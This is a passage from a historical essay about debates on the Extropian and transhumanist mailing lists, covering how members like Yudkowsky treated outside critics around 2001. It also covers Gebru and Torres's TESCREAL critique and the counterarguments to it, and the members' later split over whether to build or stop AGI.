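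The version that the association's successor, Humanity+, adopted in 2009 has a separate paragraph on risk. As reproduced in the *Transhumanist Declaration on Human Potential*, it warns of "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies", and of realistic ways to lose everything people value. But "misuse" still describes an engineered plague better than an AI that well-meaning researchers cannot control.

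### How the lists treated their critics

Bailey's report started an argument about critics that lasted into March 2001. The New York meeting almost pleased Finney. He wrote that after years of talking to a disbelieving world, he was seeing people who believed technology could transform everything, and the only problem was that "they hate the idea".

The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross told the list that it needed critics. Yudkowsky answered that one list member, Samantha Atkins, was a useful critic but that the people in New York were not, because asking hard questions "instead of just panicking over the basics" takes some intelligence and familiarity with strange futures. Sandberg agreed that they were poor critics, but he thought they had different values, not that they lacked intelligence. He expected them to try to prevent a debate by frightening politicians, as he believed they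 had done with genetic engineering in Europe. The example of genetic engineering shows that political opposition can hold a technology back.

The next day Yudkowsky went further, writing that a person may get so far beyond his critics that he has a better chance than they do of finding the flaws in his own ideology. Greg Burch, the vice president of the Extropy Institute, granted that this might be true but objected that such confidence was hard to distinguish from the sense of invincibility that paranoids and religious fundamentalists feel. He advised regularly checking one's reasoning all the way back to what ordinary people believe.

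Yudkowsky then predicted that outsiders would call the Extropians "uncritical cheerleaders" whatever they did. Newstrom replied that they should at least choose their battles, because if people came to see them as a weird cult, that reputation would last.

This exchange shows contempt for outside critics, but Extropians were also quick to criticize one another, and an officer of the institute publicly rebuked one of its best-known members. The critics in New York were mostly attacking biotechnology and corporate power, so Yudkowsky was not dismissing a case against AGI. By the end of 2002 he had found the worst flaw in his plans himself, as he had said an insider might. But Leitl had been warning him about the danger for years, and a habit of trusting his own judgment above everyone else's may have delayed the discovery.

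### Gebru and Torres on a shared ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize this milieu much more broadly. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), they group transhumanism, Extropianism and the Singularity movement with cosmism (a philosophy of expansion into space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies overlap, share roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build AGI. In their view, both people who promise utopia and people who fear extinction use enormous imagined stakes to justify building unsafe systems, while neglecting the harm AI already does.

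Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that humanity needed superintelligence soon to protect it from other dangers. The mailing lists also had personal links to the later industry, since Shane Legg had worked with Goertzel before co-founding DeepMind. Some members showed little concern for ordinary people. Goertzel quotes Moravec as saying that what people do doesn't matter, because they will be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket".

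The charge of eugenics had also been made earlier, at the New York meeting in 2001, when a campaigner against human genetic engineering warned of a movement that celebrated a "techno-eugenic posthuman future". The main arguments against slowing AI concerned enforcement, nanotechnological war and deaths from aging. None of these depends on eugenics, although the worry may be fair for some plans for human enhancement.

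Critics of Gebru and Torres object to grouping these philosophies together. The writer Ozy Brennan denies that they form a single movement and thinks Torres takes thought experiments out of context. Hughes and Eli Sennesh call the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that joins incompatible beliefs. Hughes has also criticized the Extropians. In 2002 he blamed "elitist, male, American libertarianism" for much of transhumanist politics, but distinguished it from the movement's liberal and radical democratic forms.

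The dissent on the lists is a more serious difficulty. Leitl shared nearly all of Yudkowsky's expectations about superintelligence but wanted to hold it back. By 2026 Yudkowsky wanted to stop it too, while More thought that people needed it. Vita-More told the others in their debate that they had known each other for decades and were still "not aligned". A shared ideology may explain why all of them thought AGI was possible and enormously important, but it cannot explain why some wanted to build it and others wanted to stop it.

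Gebru and Torres could reply that the shared belief is what matters, because people convinced that AGI will decide humanity's future are more likely to start companies to build it. That is probably true of some founders. But the philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that their account leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Companies and governments also want AI for profit and military power, as Vinge predicted in 1993, and would want it for those reasons even if nobody had heard of the Extropians.
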